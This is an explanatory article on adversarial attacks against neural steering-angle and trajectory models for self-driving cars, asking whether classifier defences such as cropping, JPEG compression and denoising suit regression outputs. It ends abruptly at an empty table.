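# Steering-angle regression models and input-transformation defences designed for image classifiers

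## What is a steering-angle regression model, and what are input-transformation defences?

A steering-angle regression model is a neural network that takes an image from a car's front camera and returns one continuous number, the steering command. Regression means predicting a quantity, whereas a classifier picks one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "penguin". An attacker can push the output of either kind of network far from the right answer by altering the pixels slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. In 2017 several groups working on classifiers proposed simple remedies, called input-transformation defences, that crop, resize, compress or clean every incoming image before it reaches the network. These defences rely on the fact that a cropped photograph of a penguin still shows a penguin. A steering command depends on where the road lies in the picture, so it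 is much less clear that the same treatment is harmless in a car.

### From camera image to steering command

Neural networks have steered vehicles since 1989, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN. The network was tiny by later standards but could keep a car on a public road. Its best-known modern descendant is Nvidia's DAVE-2. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes DAVE-2 in enough detail for others to copy it.

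Nvidia's engineers mounted three cameras behind the windscreen and recorded video along with a human driver's steering, which they read from the car's internal data network. They stored each steering command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road r is infinite, but 1/r passes through zero between negative values for left turns and positive values for right turns. A left-hand bend with a radius of 200 metres gives −0.005. This value is the curvature of the car's path, not an angle, but researchers use "steering angle" loosely for both. Nvidia chose 1/r because it does not depend on the geometry of a particular car.

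By late March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving, mostly in central New Jersey, by day and night and in sun, fog, rain and snow. For training they kept only stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled ten frames per second, and included extra frames of curves so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight.

The network has nine layers. Its input is a wide strip of the camera image from below the horizon, split into one plane for brightness and two for colour. A fixed layer first normalises the pixel values. Five convolutional layers follow, each of which slides small filters across the picture and records how strongly they respond at each place. Three of them use filters of 5 × 5 pixels that move two pixels at a time, which shrinks the picture; the other two use 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time. Three fully connected layers then combine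 everything into a single number. The whole network has about 250,000 adjustable parameters. Nobody labelled lane markings or road edges for it. The only teaching signal was the human's steering, and training adjusted the parameters to minimise the mean squared error

MSE = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where f(xᵢ) is the network's command for image i, yᵢ is the human's command and N is the number of images. Bojarski and colleagues also added artificially shifted and rotated images, with the steering command corrected to match. On a typical drive from Nvidia's office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the finished system steered by itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another.

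Researchers without a test fleet have relied on the Udacity dataset, which contains real road images from a front camera. The online-education company Udacity released it for a steering-prediction contest. In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained their models on 33,805 of its frames and tested them on another 5,614. They rescaled the steering angle to between −1 and 1.

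Two measures summarise a model's errors on such a test set. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error, (1/N) Σ |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ|. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared error above, and it weighs rare large errors more heavily than the MAE does. If a model is off by 0.01 on nine frames and by 0.5 on the tenth, its MAE is 0.059 and its RMSE is 0.158.

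On the Udacity data, a model that ignores the image and always predicts "straight ahead" has an RMSE of 0.207. Deng and colleagues trained three models: a copy of DAVE-2 (0.106), a contest entry named Epoch (0.096), and VGG16, an image classifier whose last layer they replaced to output an angle (0.091). Each has roughly half the error of the "straight ahead" model and would have placed between sixth and eighth on the contest's leaderboard. The DAVE-2 copy takes images of 128 × 128 pixels and has 6.3 million parameters, about 25 times as many as Nvidia reported for the original. Robustness results "on DAVE-2" can therefore come from a similar but much larger model.

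### Adversarial perturbations and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that an attacker chooses in order to make the model's output wrong. In the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, the attacker works out for every pixel whether raising or lowering its value would increase the model's error, and then moves all the pixels one small step ε in the harmful direction:

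x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the clean image, y the correct answer and J the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Iterative attacks repeat the step several times. Optimisation-based attacks search for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted label; the standard example is Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's. The gradient method can be applied to any model with a differentiable loss, including steering models. But some classifier attacks don't carry over. Deng and colleagues left out Carlini and Wagner's method and DeepFool because both rely on features of classifiers, such as the boundary between two classes, that a steering model lacks.

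The danger of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, he has full access to the model, including its architecture, weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, he can only submit images and see the outputs, so he trains a substitute model and attacks that, hoping the perturbation transfers to the real one. He may also know about the defence, but papers use inconsistent terms for whether he does. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, use "gray-box" for an attacker who has the classifier's weights but is unaware of the defence in front of it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, call much the same situation "white-box", but concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper word. An informed attacker knows which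 defence is in use and optimises against it. Much of the favourable evidence for these defences comes from tests against attackers who were not informed.

### The defences as their inventors built them

An input-transformation defence applies a transformation g to an image before passing it to the classifier h. Guo and colleagues describe the goal as making the prediction on the transformed attacked image x′ match the prediction on the clean image x, so that h(g(x′)) = h(x). They tried five transformations on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

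The first defence on their list is cropping and rescaling. They cut 30 random squares of 90 × 90 pixels, each about a sixth of the picture, from every 224 × 224 image, enlarged them to full size, and averaged the classifier's predictions. They expected this to help because an adversarial perturbation works only at the right place and scale, and a crop changes both.

Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression instead aim to shrink the perturbation. Rounding the image to 3 bits leaves eight levels per colour value rather than the usual 256, which removes most small variations. JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100 similarly discards small variations.

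Total variance minimisation randomly discards about half of an image's pixels, then constructs an image that is consistent with the remaining pixels and has the least difference between neighbouring ones. This should remove small, localised perturbations, but it also removes some of the picture's real structure in detailed regions. Guo and colleagues noticed this loss and expected it to do little harm because no adversary had designed those changes, which is a sensible expectation for class labels.

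Image quilting is the most drastic of these defences because it keeps none of the pixels the attacker changed. It rebuilds the whole image from 5 × 5 pixel pieces of clean photographs, replacing each part of the image with a similar piece from a library of a million.

With the averaged crops, the classifier labelled 40–60% of images correctly under gray-box attacks, compared with 76% without an attack. With total variance minimisation or quilting, it labelled 30–40% correctly. Results improved when the classifier was also trained on transformed images, and the best defence eliminated 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box ones.

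Several of these methods use randomness, but the defence that Xie, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) relies on it entirely. They enlarge each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then place it at a random position on a black 331 × 331 canvas, which gives 12,528 possible arrangements. They reasoned that an iterative attack fits its perturbation so closely to one network that slight rescaling or displacement ruins it, and that an attacker cannot know in advance which arrangement will be used. The defence requires no retraining. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the accuracy of one classifier, Inception-v3, from 100% to 0%, but accuracy was 96.9% when the random layers were added and the attacker did not know about them. The defence was less effective against a simpler one-step attack, and at that attack's strongest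 setting it raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%. Combined with adversarial training (training on attacked images), the method came second among 107 teams in the defence contest at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference, a ranking also recorded in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

A learned denoiser, a second network trained to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the image, won first place. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) introduced an earlier one in *APE-GAN*. They trained a generator to turn attacked images back into clean ones by penalising pixel differences and pitting it against another network trained to tell restored images from originals. On ImageNet, this cut the error rate under the one-step attack from 72.9% to 40.1% but raised it on clean images from 22.9% to 24.0%.

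The winning team, Liao and colleagues, found that restoring the pixels is a poor goal. They compared two denoisers that both aimed at pixel accuracy. On weakly attacked images, one left an average pixel error of 0.014 and the other 0.036, yet the classifier got only 20.0% of the first one's images right and 51.4% of the second one's. Their explanation is that the classifier amplifies whatever noise remains, layer by layer, until a trace of it in the pixels becomes a large error in the output. So they changed the objective. Their guided denoiser minimises

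L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

where x̂ is the cleaned image and f_l is the activity of a late layer of the classifier, for instance the class scores. The cleaned image no longer has to match the original pixel by pixel, provided that it leads the classifier to the same scores. Nothing in this objective protects details that an object classifier ignores, and the exact position of a lane line may well be one of them.

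Cropping, resizing and padding are geometric transformations, which move pixels. Bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, total variance minimisation, quilting and denoising are filtering transformations, which change pixel values without moving anything. The difference hardly mattered to their designers, because all four groups scored their defences by whether the classifier still named the right object. By that measure, Xie and colleagues reported that their random layers did almost no damage to clean images, since 97.3% to 99.3% of the labels stayed correct, even though the defence can shift the whole picture by up to 32 pixels. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still includes both the guided denoiser and the wider family of input transformations.

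### The claim about rotation and denoising

Deng and colleagues considered which of these defences would work in a driving model and dismissed most of them in a few sentences. They wrote that rotating an image may not affect a classifier but "will cause a big prediction error" in a regression driving model. They added that an adversarial denoiser has the same problem because it must also transform the image.

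They did not test either statement. Their experiments cover adversarial training, defensive distillation (training a second model on the outputs of the first), a monitor that detects spikes in the computer's workload, and feature squeezing. Feature squeezing reduces an image's bit depth and smooths it, but they used it only to flag images when the model's predictions for the original and squeezed versions differed too much. They did not rotate images or run a denoiser, and they cited no measurements by anyone else.

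The assertion is plausible for rotation anyway, because Nvidia had to correct the steering command whenever it rotated a training image.

Deng and colleagues treat geometric transformations and denoising as one mechanism, but only the geometric transformations have an obvious reason to harm a steering model. They attribute "randomly clipping and rotating" to Guo and colleagues, whose list of five transformations does not include rotation. "Clipping" presumably means cropping, which is on the list. Cropping also moves pixels, so the concern about rotation may apply to it, but that needs its own argument and measurement. The denoiser they cite is APE-GAN, which Shen and colleagues designed to return the same scene with small changes to the pixel values. It does not move pixels, so any harm to a steering model must arise in some other way, such as smearing a faint lane marking, and we can infer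 little about the size of that harm from the case against rotation.

### What driving models output in 2026

Few current systems output a bare steering angle. Nvidia stopped doing so in PilotNet, the successor to DAVE-2, and *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains why. The same steering angle produces different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. A single angle also doesn't show where the car is heading next, and it is hard to combine with a separate obstacle detector. PilotNet instead outputs a trajectory, a line of 3D points ahead of the car, which a separate controller follows. The training trajectories have 100 points, one metre apart.

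According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), trajectories have become the dominant output in research on driving networks that run from camera to plan. Nvidia's Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that also writes out reasons for its manoeuvres, predicts 64 waypoints at ten per second, or 6.4 seconds of driving. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) score it by average displacement error, the mean distance between predicted and actual waypoints and the counterpart of MAE for steering. The error on clean images was 2.00 metres. Nvidia has since renamed the model Alpamayo 1 (NVIDIA, *Alpamayo 1*). The newest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights came out in August 2026, has up to 34 billion parameters and, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, still predicts 64 waypoints.

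Comma.ai's driver-assistance software, openpilot, has moved closer to DAVE-2. Its release notes, in *github commaai/openpilot v0.9.6*, describe a model that directly outputs curvature for steering, the same quantity (1/r) that DAVE-2 used in 2016. An outside analysis of the code by kvynlim, *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, lists desired curvature and desired acceleration among the current driving network's outputs, but comma.ai has not confirmed this. Hajnorouzali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Based End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning at Intersections*, deployed their own curvature model in openpilot and evaluated it with the same kind of error measures as earlier models, reporting an MAE of 0.028 and an RMSE of 0.034.

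Curvatures and waypoints, like angles, are continuous outputs, so an altered image can change them by a little or a lot. The controller that follows the model's plan may not correct the error. *Lao Siji* (2026), a project that runs openpilot in a simulator built from real recordings, passes the plan through an extra layer that adjusts its timing before it reaches the controller. When the developers gave the controller the raw plan instead, the plan sometimes required more braking than the car could deliver, and the controller responded by steering. The car spun in 32 of 433 test scenes.

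## How does robustness differ when the output is an angle instead of a class?

Because a steering command can be wrong by any amount, nobody can call a steering model robust without first deciding how far its output may move. Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, give the definitions for both kinds of model side by side. They work with sums of decision trees, but the definitions involve only inputs and outputs, so they fit neural networks too. A classifier C is ε-robust at an image x if

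C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < ε

and a regression model f is (ε, δ)-robust at x if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < ε.

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images. Some researchers measure it by the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ distance), others by the square root of the summed squared changes (the L2 distance), so a value of ε means little unless the distance measure is given. Both definitions of robustness apply to a single image. To describe a whole model, Einziger and colleagues calculate the share of test images for which the definition holds.

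The second definition also requires choosing a number, δ, which does not come from the model. The same model under the same attack can be robust at δ = 0.3 and fail at δ = 0.1.

### What the margin absorbs

A classifier also computes continuous numbers on the way to its answer. It gives every class a score and returns the class with the highest one. The lead of the winner over the runner-up is the margin, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, write as

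q(x) = f_k(x) − max_{j≠k} f_j(x)

where k is the predicted class. Suppose the scores are 0.80 for "penguin", 0.15 for "puffin" and 0.05 for "gull", a margin of 0.65. If an attack changes them to 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the scores have moved a lot and the answer is still "penguin". The answer changes only when the margin is used up.

How large a perturbation that takes depends on how steeply the scores respond to the image. A Lipschitz constant puts a ceiling on this: it is a number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. If L limits the margin in this way, no perturbation smaller than q(x)/L can change the label, a result that Zhang and colleagues credit to Tsuzuku and co-workers. With a margin of 0.65 and L = 0.5, the label is safe up to a distance of 1.3. For a steering model with a constant K of 0.5, the same reasoning gives only

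|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖

so a perturbation of size 1.3 can move the output by up to 0.65, and one of size 0.13 by up to 0.065. There is no size below which the formula guarantees that nothing happens.

Rearranging this shows that the model is (ε, δ)-robust whenever ε ≤ δ/K, which has the same form as q(x)/L, with the tolerance δ in place of the margin q(x). But the margin is a property of the classifier that training can enlarge, whereas the tester chooses the tolerance. A shift in the angle that stays within the tolerance still changes how the car steers.

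Input-transformation defences such as cropping and compression can alter every class score, and so can any perturbation that remains afterwards. A classifier's prediction is still correct as long as the right class scores highest. A steering model has no such margin, so both effects change the steering command directly.

Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, sorted Udacity's steering angles into three classes. On their scale, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, angles below −0.15 are "left", those above 0.15 are "right" and the rest are "straight", so the cut-offs lie 3.75 degrees either side of zero. Suppose a model predicts −10 degrees on a left-hand bend and an attack moves this to −8. The label is "left" both times, so a classification test records no damage, while a regression test records a change of 2 degrees. On a straight road, the prediction can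 vary within a band 7.5 degrees wide without changing the label. But near a cut-off, a shift from −3.8 to −3.7 degrees changes the label and counts as a complete failure.

### How much movement to expect

Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, argue that a regression model's output should not stay fixed when its input changes. Defences for classifiers aim for zero change in output under small perturbations, and the proofs that certain classifiers are safe depend on this. In regression, one must expect "some change in response for any change in the input". A model of house prices, one of their test cases, has to change its prediction when the houses get slightly larger. Only a constant model never responds to its input. A steering model that always outputs "straight ahead" is (ε, 0)-robust for every ε, but its error is about twice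 that of a trained network.

A good model should move as much as the right answer moves. If f* is the true relation between input and output, the ideal training rule would penalise the model only when |f(x) − f(x + Δ)| is larger than |f*(x) − f*(x + Δ)|. Nguyen and Raff express this goal as a local Lipschitz constant, a limit K_x that differs from one input to the next:

|f(x) − f(x + Δ)| < K_x · ‖Δ‖

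A single constant limiting how far the model's output may move has to be large enough for the steepest part of the true function f*, so it protects the flat parts poorly. Since f* is unknown, one defence estimates the permitted movement from the training data, as the difference between a training example's answer and its nearest neighbour's. During training, it penalises the model only when small random perturbations move its output further than that. It reportedly worked better than earlier defences on five data sets, all tables of numbers such as crime statistics and readings from a ship's gas turbine.

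For camera images, "any change" is too strong. Faint noise across the sky doesn't change the correct steering command, and Nguyen and Raff assume in their experiments that the perturbation leaves the true answer unchanged. Their argument fits geometric transformations much better, because shifting or rotating the image moves the road and may also change the correct command. The ideal K_x is therefore close to zero for adversarial noise but not for a rotation. A defence that moves pixels to weaken noise exposes the model to both the noise and a geometric transformation.

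Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, worked out what the movement of the true function costs. They asked how small the error under attack can be with the best possible learning method, if the true function is the hardest one in a broad class of smooth functions. With n training examples, d input dimensions and an attacker who can move the input by a distance of up to r, the expected squared error is of the order of

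r² + n^(−2β/(2β + d))

where β, here at least 1, measures how smooth the true function is. The second term is the ordinary error of learning from limited data, and it shrinks as n grows. The first remains however much data one collects, because it comes from the difference between the true function at the original input and at the altered one. In classification this difference is zero wherever both inputs have the same true label.

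The formula also shows that an attack leaves the error at the same order as before if r² does not exceed the second term. The model's own inaccuracy masks such small attacks, which is the closest regression comes to having a margin. The formula does not give a realistic prediction for steering networks, though. A colour image of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 dimensions, so with Udacity's 33,805 training frames and β = 1 the second term is 0.9996, which would mean the model had learned almost nothing from them. Trained models do learn from these frames, so steering from real road images must be much easier than the theory's worst case.

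A low error in ordinary tests does not show that a regression model is robust. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) proved that a model that fits noisy training data exactly or almost exactly cannot be as robust as the best possible model. The fitted curve needs spikes to pass through every noisy data point, and an attacker can reach a spike by changing the input slightly. More training data can make this worse because it adds spikes. In one simulation with a single input variable and 80 training points, a method that fits the data exactly had a median squared error of 0.093, compared with 0.072 for a smoother method. When the attacker could shift the input by 0.05, on a range from −2 to 2, the errors rose to 0.827 and 0.158 respectively.

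Recorded human steering is also noisy because drivers constantly make small corrections, so a network that reproduces every recorded angle might be fragile for the same reason. It is uncertain how far this applies to camera images, because Peng and Yang also found that the damage can decrease as the number of input dimensions grows.

### The same task attacked as classification and as regression

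Chernikova and colleagues attacked both the classification and regression versions of the steering task. They assume an attacker who knows the model completely and has taken over one of the car's electronic control units. The attacker sends forged camera images over the car's internal network, which does not check who sent them.

For the three-way version, the study used Carlini and Wagner's method, which minimises the sum of the perturbation σ's size and a penalty that reaches its minimum once the image receives the label the attacker wants. The study targeted both wrong classes for each of 300 images. On its version of the Epoch network, which had labelled 90% of clean images correctly, all 600 attempts succeeded with an L2 distance of no more than 0.82. Spread evenly over the 49,152 pixel values, that is 0.0037 each on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one brightness level out of 255. On a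 network modelled on DAVE-2, complete success required distances of up to 121.01. Spread evenly, that is more than half of the full brightness range for every value, so the attacks on the hardest images cannot have been subtle.

For the regression version they kept the size of σ and replaced the penalty with the model's squared error:

minimise ‖σ‖₂ − c · (F(x + σ) − y)²

Here F is the model, y is the correct angle and c is a weight. In the classification attack, the penalty stops falling once the label has flipped. Squared error has no such stopping point, so the attacker can always raise c to get a larger error with a more visible perturbation. Chernikova and colleagues chose c = 100 as the best compromise, and the attack strength they report depends partly on that choice.

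They ran this attack on 100 images with the Epoch network. For 90% of the images, the perturbation was smaller than 0.57. The squared error grew by a factor of 2.43 for the median image, by more than 20 for a tenth of the images, and by 69 in the worst case. The worst-case ratio is large mainly because the model's original prediction was almost exactly right. The largest squared error after the attack was 0.014, which corresponds to 3 degrees, so the error that grew 69-fold must have started at no more than 0.0002, or about a third of a degree. (A caption in the paper gives 0.05 for one attacked image, or 5.6 degrees, which does not agree with the stated maximum.) In the example they illustrate, the prediction moved from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees.

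When the Epoch network was used as a classifier, the attacker could make it assign any label to any image, but perturbations of similar size caused errors of a few degrees when it was used as a regression model. This does not make the regression model safer, because a different value of c would have given different errors, and a car that holds a 3-degree error for long enough leaves its lane. The 100% success rate against the classifier also does not show that the attack would make a car turn right instead of left, because that test did not measure steering angles.

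Chernikova and colleagues adapted Carlini and Wagner's method to regression by replacing one term, a year before Deng and colleagues left out both that method and DeepFool because they thought neither could be adapted. DeepFool is harder to adapt because it estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and steps just across it, and a steering model has no such boundary. A tester could define one, such as the set of images for which the output differs by exactly 0.3 from the original prediction, but the result would then depend on the choice of 0.3 as much as on the model.

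### Counting attacks above a threshold

Deng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it moved the steering angle, on a scale from −1 to 1, by more than 0.3 from the model's own prediction on the clean image. They chose this deviation threshold partly by drawing the car's path onto a road image for deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.3, the car clearly turned the wrong way. They do not give the threshold in degrees.

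They ran five white-box attacks on the three models introduced earlier (Epoch, the DAVE-2 copy and VGG16). The first was the gradient sign method in five small steps. The second was an optimisation that looks for a small perturbation which brings the output close to f(x) + Δ, where Δ is the shift the attacker wants. The third, AdvGAN, trains a generator network to produce perturbations with the same effect. The other two are "universal" versions of the optimisation and the generator, which use one fixed perturbation for every image. The success rates were:

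| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 copy | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, five steps | 59.2% | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| Optimisation | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Optimisation, universal | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| AdvGAN | 100% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| AdvGAN, universal | 99.8% | 96.4% | 96.3% |

An attacker with full access can almost always push all three models past the threshold. The universal results are more worrying in practice, because the attacker can prepare a single pattern in advance and add it to every frame with almost no computation. Deng and colleagues magnified the generator's perturbations and found that they resembled the yellow and white lane lines in the image, which suggests that the perturbations target the features the models use to steer.

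The table is less useful for comparing attacks, because Deng and colleagues fixed the definition's δ but let ε vary between attacks. The gradient method used a step parameter of 0.01, whereas AdvGAN could change a pixel value by up to 0.3.

Success rates also don't show how far an attack shifts the prediction. On one road image, Epoch predicted −0.042 without an attack, 0.267 under the optimisation attack and 0.674 under the universal version. These shifts of 0.31 and 0.72 each count as one success. The gradient method shifted the prediction by 0.07, which did not count as a success.

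The 0.3 threshold, about three times the models' ordinary RMSE, can also understate an attack's effect. An attack that shifted every prediction by 0.25 would have a success rate of zero, yet it would raise VGG16's RMSE from 0.091 to about 0.27 if the shift were unrelated to the model's existing errors. That is worse than the 0.207 RMSE of a model that ignores the camera.

Deng and colleagues varied the threshold. Below 0.3, the success rates of the universal optimisation and AdvGAN attacks hardly changed, and from 0.3 upwards all five attacks became less successful. They took this as support for their choice of threshold. But they use the same symbol, Δ, for the threshold and for the shift the attacks are designed to produce. An attack designed to produce a shift of 0.3 isn't optimised to go much further, so success rates may fall beyond that point more because of the attack's target than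 because the models resist it.

The threshold may also explain part of Deng and colleagues' most surprising result. For the black-box setting, they took the universal attacks and AdvGAN and tried each model's perturbations on the other two. The average success rate was only 4%. Universal perturbations made on VGG16 succeeded against the DAVE-2 copy 30.0% of the time, but no other combination reached 10%.

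Earlier studies of classifiers found that perturbations often transfer between networks with different architectures. The usual explanation is that networks trained on the same task learn similar decision boundaries. Deng and colleagues offer the hypothesis, for others to check, that regression models may fit the data with quite different surfaces. A simpler possibility is that the perturbations transferred, but only weakly. A perturbation that moves the second model's output by 0.15 has transferred in any ordinary sense, but it counts as a failure if the threshold is 0.3. Average shifts would show which explanation is right, but Deng and colleagues report only success rates for transfer. For the same reason, the evidence for their advice to keep the details of driving models secret is weaker than the 4% figure suggests.

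### What other measures leave out

Averages can also hide differences between attacks. For example, three hypothetical attacks on ten frames of video could each produce a mean absolute change of 0.1 in the output, on the same scale from −1 to 1. The first changes every output by +0.1. The second alternates between changes of +0.1 and −0.1. The third changes one output by +1 and leaves the other nine unchanged.

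| Measure | Steady shift | Alternating shift | Single large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute shift | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Root mean square shift | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Largest shift | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Mean signed shift | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Success rate at a threshold of 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The first attack pulls the car steadily to one side, the second makes it twitch and the third jerks the wheel once, but the mean absolute shift is the same for all three. The signed mean separates the steady pull from the twitching, but a tester who reported only the signed mean would miss the twitching. Only the jerk exceeds a threshold of 0.3. No single row of the table would be enough to judge an attack on a moving car.

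Measured robustness also depends on the reference point. Chernikova and colleagues measured the distance to the correct angle, while Deng and colleagues measured the distance to the model's own clean prediction. If the correct value is 0, the clean prediction 0.2 and the attacked prediction −0.15, Deng and colleagues' measure counts the attack as a success because the output has moved by 0.35, even though the steering error has fallen from 0.2 to 0.15. The clean prediction is still a practical reference point because it is available during use, when the correct answer is unknown. Zhang and Frank (2026) centre their guarantee on it for this reason in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*.

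"Worst case" can mean the largest shift among the tested images, as in the table above, or the largest shift that any perturbation within the allowed distance could cause. An attack gives only a lower limit for the latter, since a better attack might find a larger shift. An upper limit requires a proof. Zhang and Frank point out that proofs for classifiers deal with decision boundaries, whereas proofs for regression models have to bound the size of the change in the output.

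Finally, a robustness measure should fit the attacker's goal. Attacks on classifiers can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular label. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, found this distinction too coarse for continuous outputs and added an intermediate category, the semi-targeted attack, in which the attacker does as much damage as possible while keeping the output within limits. For instance, the attacker might push the output only upwards, or keep the error small enough to avoid suspicion. In steering, an attacker might want the car to drift towards oncoming traffic without a sudden movement that would alert the driver.

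Heinrich and colleagues combine the loss of accuracy and the attacker's progress towards their goal into one score from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust). A network that forecast wind power for all of Germany from weather maps scored below 0.10 before adversarial training and above 0.46 after it. The score is useful for ranking models, but it does not show how large the error may be in megawatts for a wind forecast or in degrees for a steering model.

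## Why does a small rotation, shift or crop change the steering angle?

A geometric transformation moves the road in the image but doesn't move the car, so a steering angle that is correct for the altered image is wrong for the car's actual position. Simple geometry is enough to estimate the size of this error before running a network.

### What the altered picture looks like

The simplest model of a camera is the pinhole camera, in which every ray of light passes through a single point and lands on a flat image. An object at an angle θ from the camera's axis appears

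x = f · tan θ

pixels from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. An image 200 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view has f = 100 / tan 30°, or about 173 pixels. These figures, like the others in this example, are illustrative and do not describe a particular car.

When a car drives along the middle of a straight lane, the road meets the horizon at the centre of the image. Shifting the image 10 pixels to the right moves that point to arctan(10/173) = 3.3 degrees right of the camera's axis. The camera would have recorded almost the same image if the car had been pointing 3.3 degrees to the left of the road. The match is close in the middle of the image, where the distant road is, but less close at the sides, where a real turn of 3.3 degrees would move objects by 13 or 14 pixels instead of 10.

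When a car drifts sideways in its lane, nearby ground shifts further across the view than distant ground. Pomerleau therefore moved the pixels at the bottom more than those at the top when he made artificial training images for ALVINN, as he describes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. In the illustrative camera, drifting half a metre sideways moves the road surface 10 metres ahead by 8.7 pixels and the surface 50 metres ahead by only 1.7. A uniform shift moves both equally, so it looks like a turn rather than a sideways drift.

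Rotating the image in its own plane tilts the horizon, as happens on real roads when a car leans to one side. Aarya (2023), in *Towards Increasing the Robustness of Predictive Steering-Control Autonomous Navigation Systems*, estimated that a wheel dropping 62 millimetres into an average pothole tilts the dash-cam image by about 4 degrees. This is probably too high, because the calculation ignores the suspension, as Aarya acknowledges, and doubles the depth of the hole. If one side of a car 1.78 metres wide drops by 62 millimetres and the other side stays level, the car tilts by 2 degrees. A 10-degree rotation is far more than a pothole of this depth would cause.

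Cropping the edges off a picture and enlarging the rest to the original size makes everything look closer, as a longer lens would. If the enlargement factor is m, a patch of road 10 metres ahead appears where a patch 10/m metres ahead normally would, but its apparent distance to the left or right of the car stays the same. A centred crop therefore calls for no extra steering on a straight road with the car in the middle of its lane, but it makes bends look sharper. A road of radius r moves sideways by about Z²/(2r) over a distance Z, so compressing the distances ahead by a factor of m makes the curvature look m² times as large. Cutting a tenth off the picture's width and height gives m = 1.11 and makes a bend with a radius of 200 metres look like one with a radius of 162 metres. An off-centre crop also shifts the picture.

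### How much steering the altered picture calls for

Turning a false view into a steering angle requires a steering rule. In pure pursuit, a common one, the vehicle steers along a circular arc to a target point some distance ahead on the desired path. The name comes from the idea that the vehicle is chasing a point that keeps moving along the path, and *Implementation of the Pure Pursuit Path Tracking Algorithm* compares this to the way people look ahead when they drive.

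If the target is a distance l_d away, at an angle α from the direction in which the car is pointing, the arc has a radius of R = l_d / (2 sin α). The tutorial *Pure Pursuit* derives this from the triangle formed by the rear wheel, the target and the centre of the arc. The front wheels then have to turn by

δ = arctan(L/R) = arctan(2 L sin α / l_d)

where L is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear wheels.

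The 10-pixel shift (α = 3.3°) is only 5% of the picture's width. With a look-ahead distance of 10 metres and a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, it requires an arc with a radius of 87 metres and a front-wheel angle of 1.85 degrees. Many cars have a steering ratio of about 16 (16 degrees at the steering wheel for each degree at the front wheels), so the driver would turn the steering wheel about 30 degrees. In DAVE-2's units, the steering command is 0.0115, more than twice the command for a bend with a 200-metre radius.

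The size of the steering change depends heavily on the look-ahead distance. In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau found that looking ahead by the distance the car covers in two to three seconds gave stable control between 5 and 55 miles per hour. By that rule, a look-ahead of 10 metres suits a car moving at 12 to 18 km/h. At 50 km/h the look-ahead would be about 30 metres, and the same shift would call for only 10 degrees at the steering wheel. Human drivers respond about as strongly. In an experiment that Pomerleau cites, people driving at 50 km/h corrected a 1-degree heading error by steering along an arc with a radius of 719 to 970 metres, which scales to 9 to 12 degrees at the steering wheel for a 3.3-degree error.

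The effect of an in-plane rotation on the steering angle depends on which part of the picture the network uses. Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres above the road, the lane is 3.5 metres wide, and the picture turns about the point where the road meets the horizon. A line down the middle of the lane is vertical in the original picture. Rotating the picture by φ makes the line lean, which normally means that it is to one side of the car, in this case by 1.4 · tan φ metres. The midpoint between the lines at the two edges of the lane moves further. The table gives both results, with the smaller first.

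| Change to the picture | How the road appears | Extra angle at the steering wheel, 10 m look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
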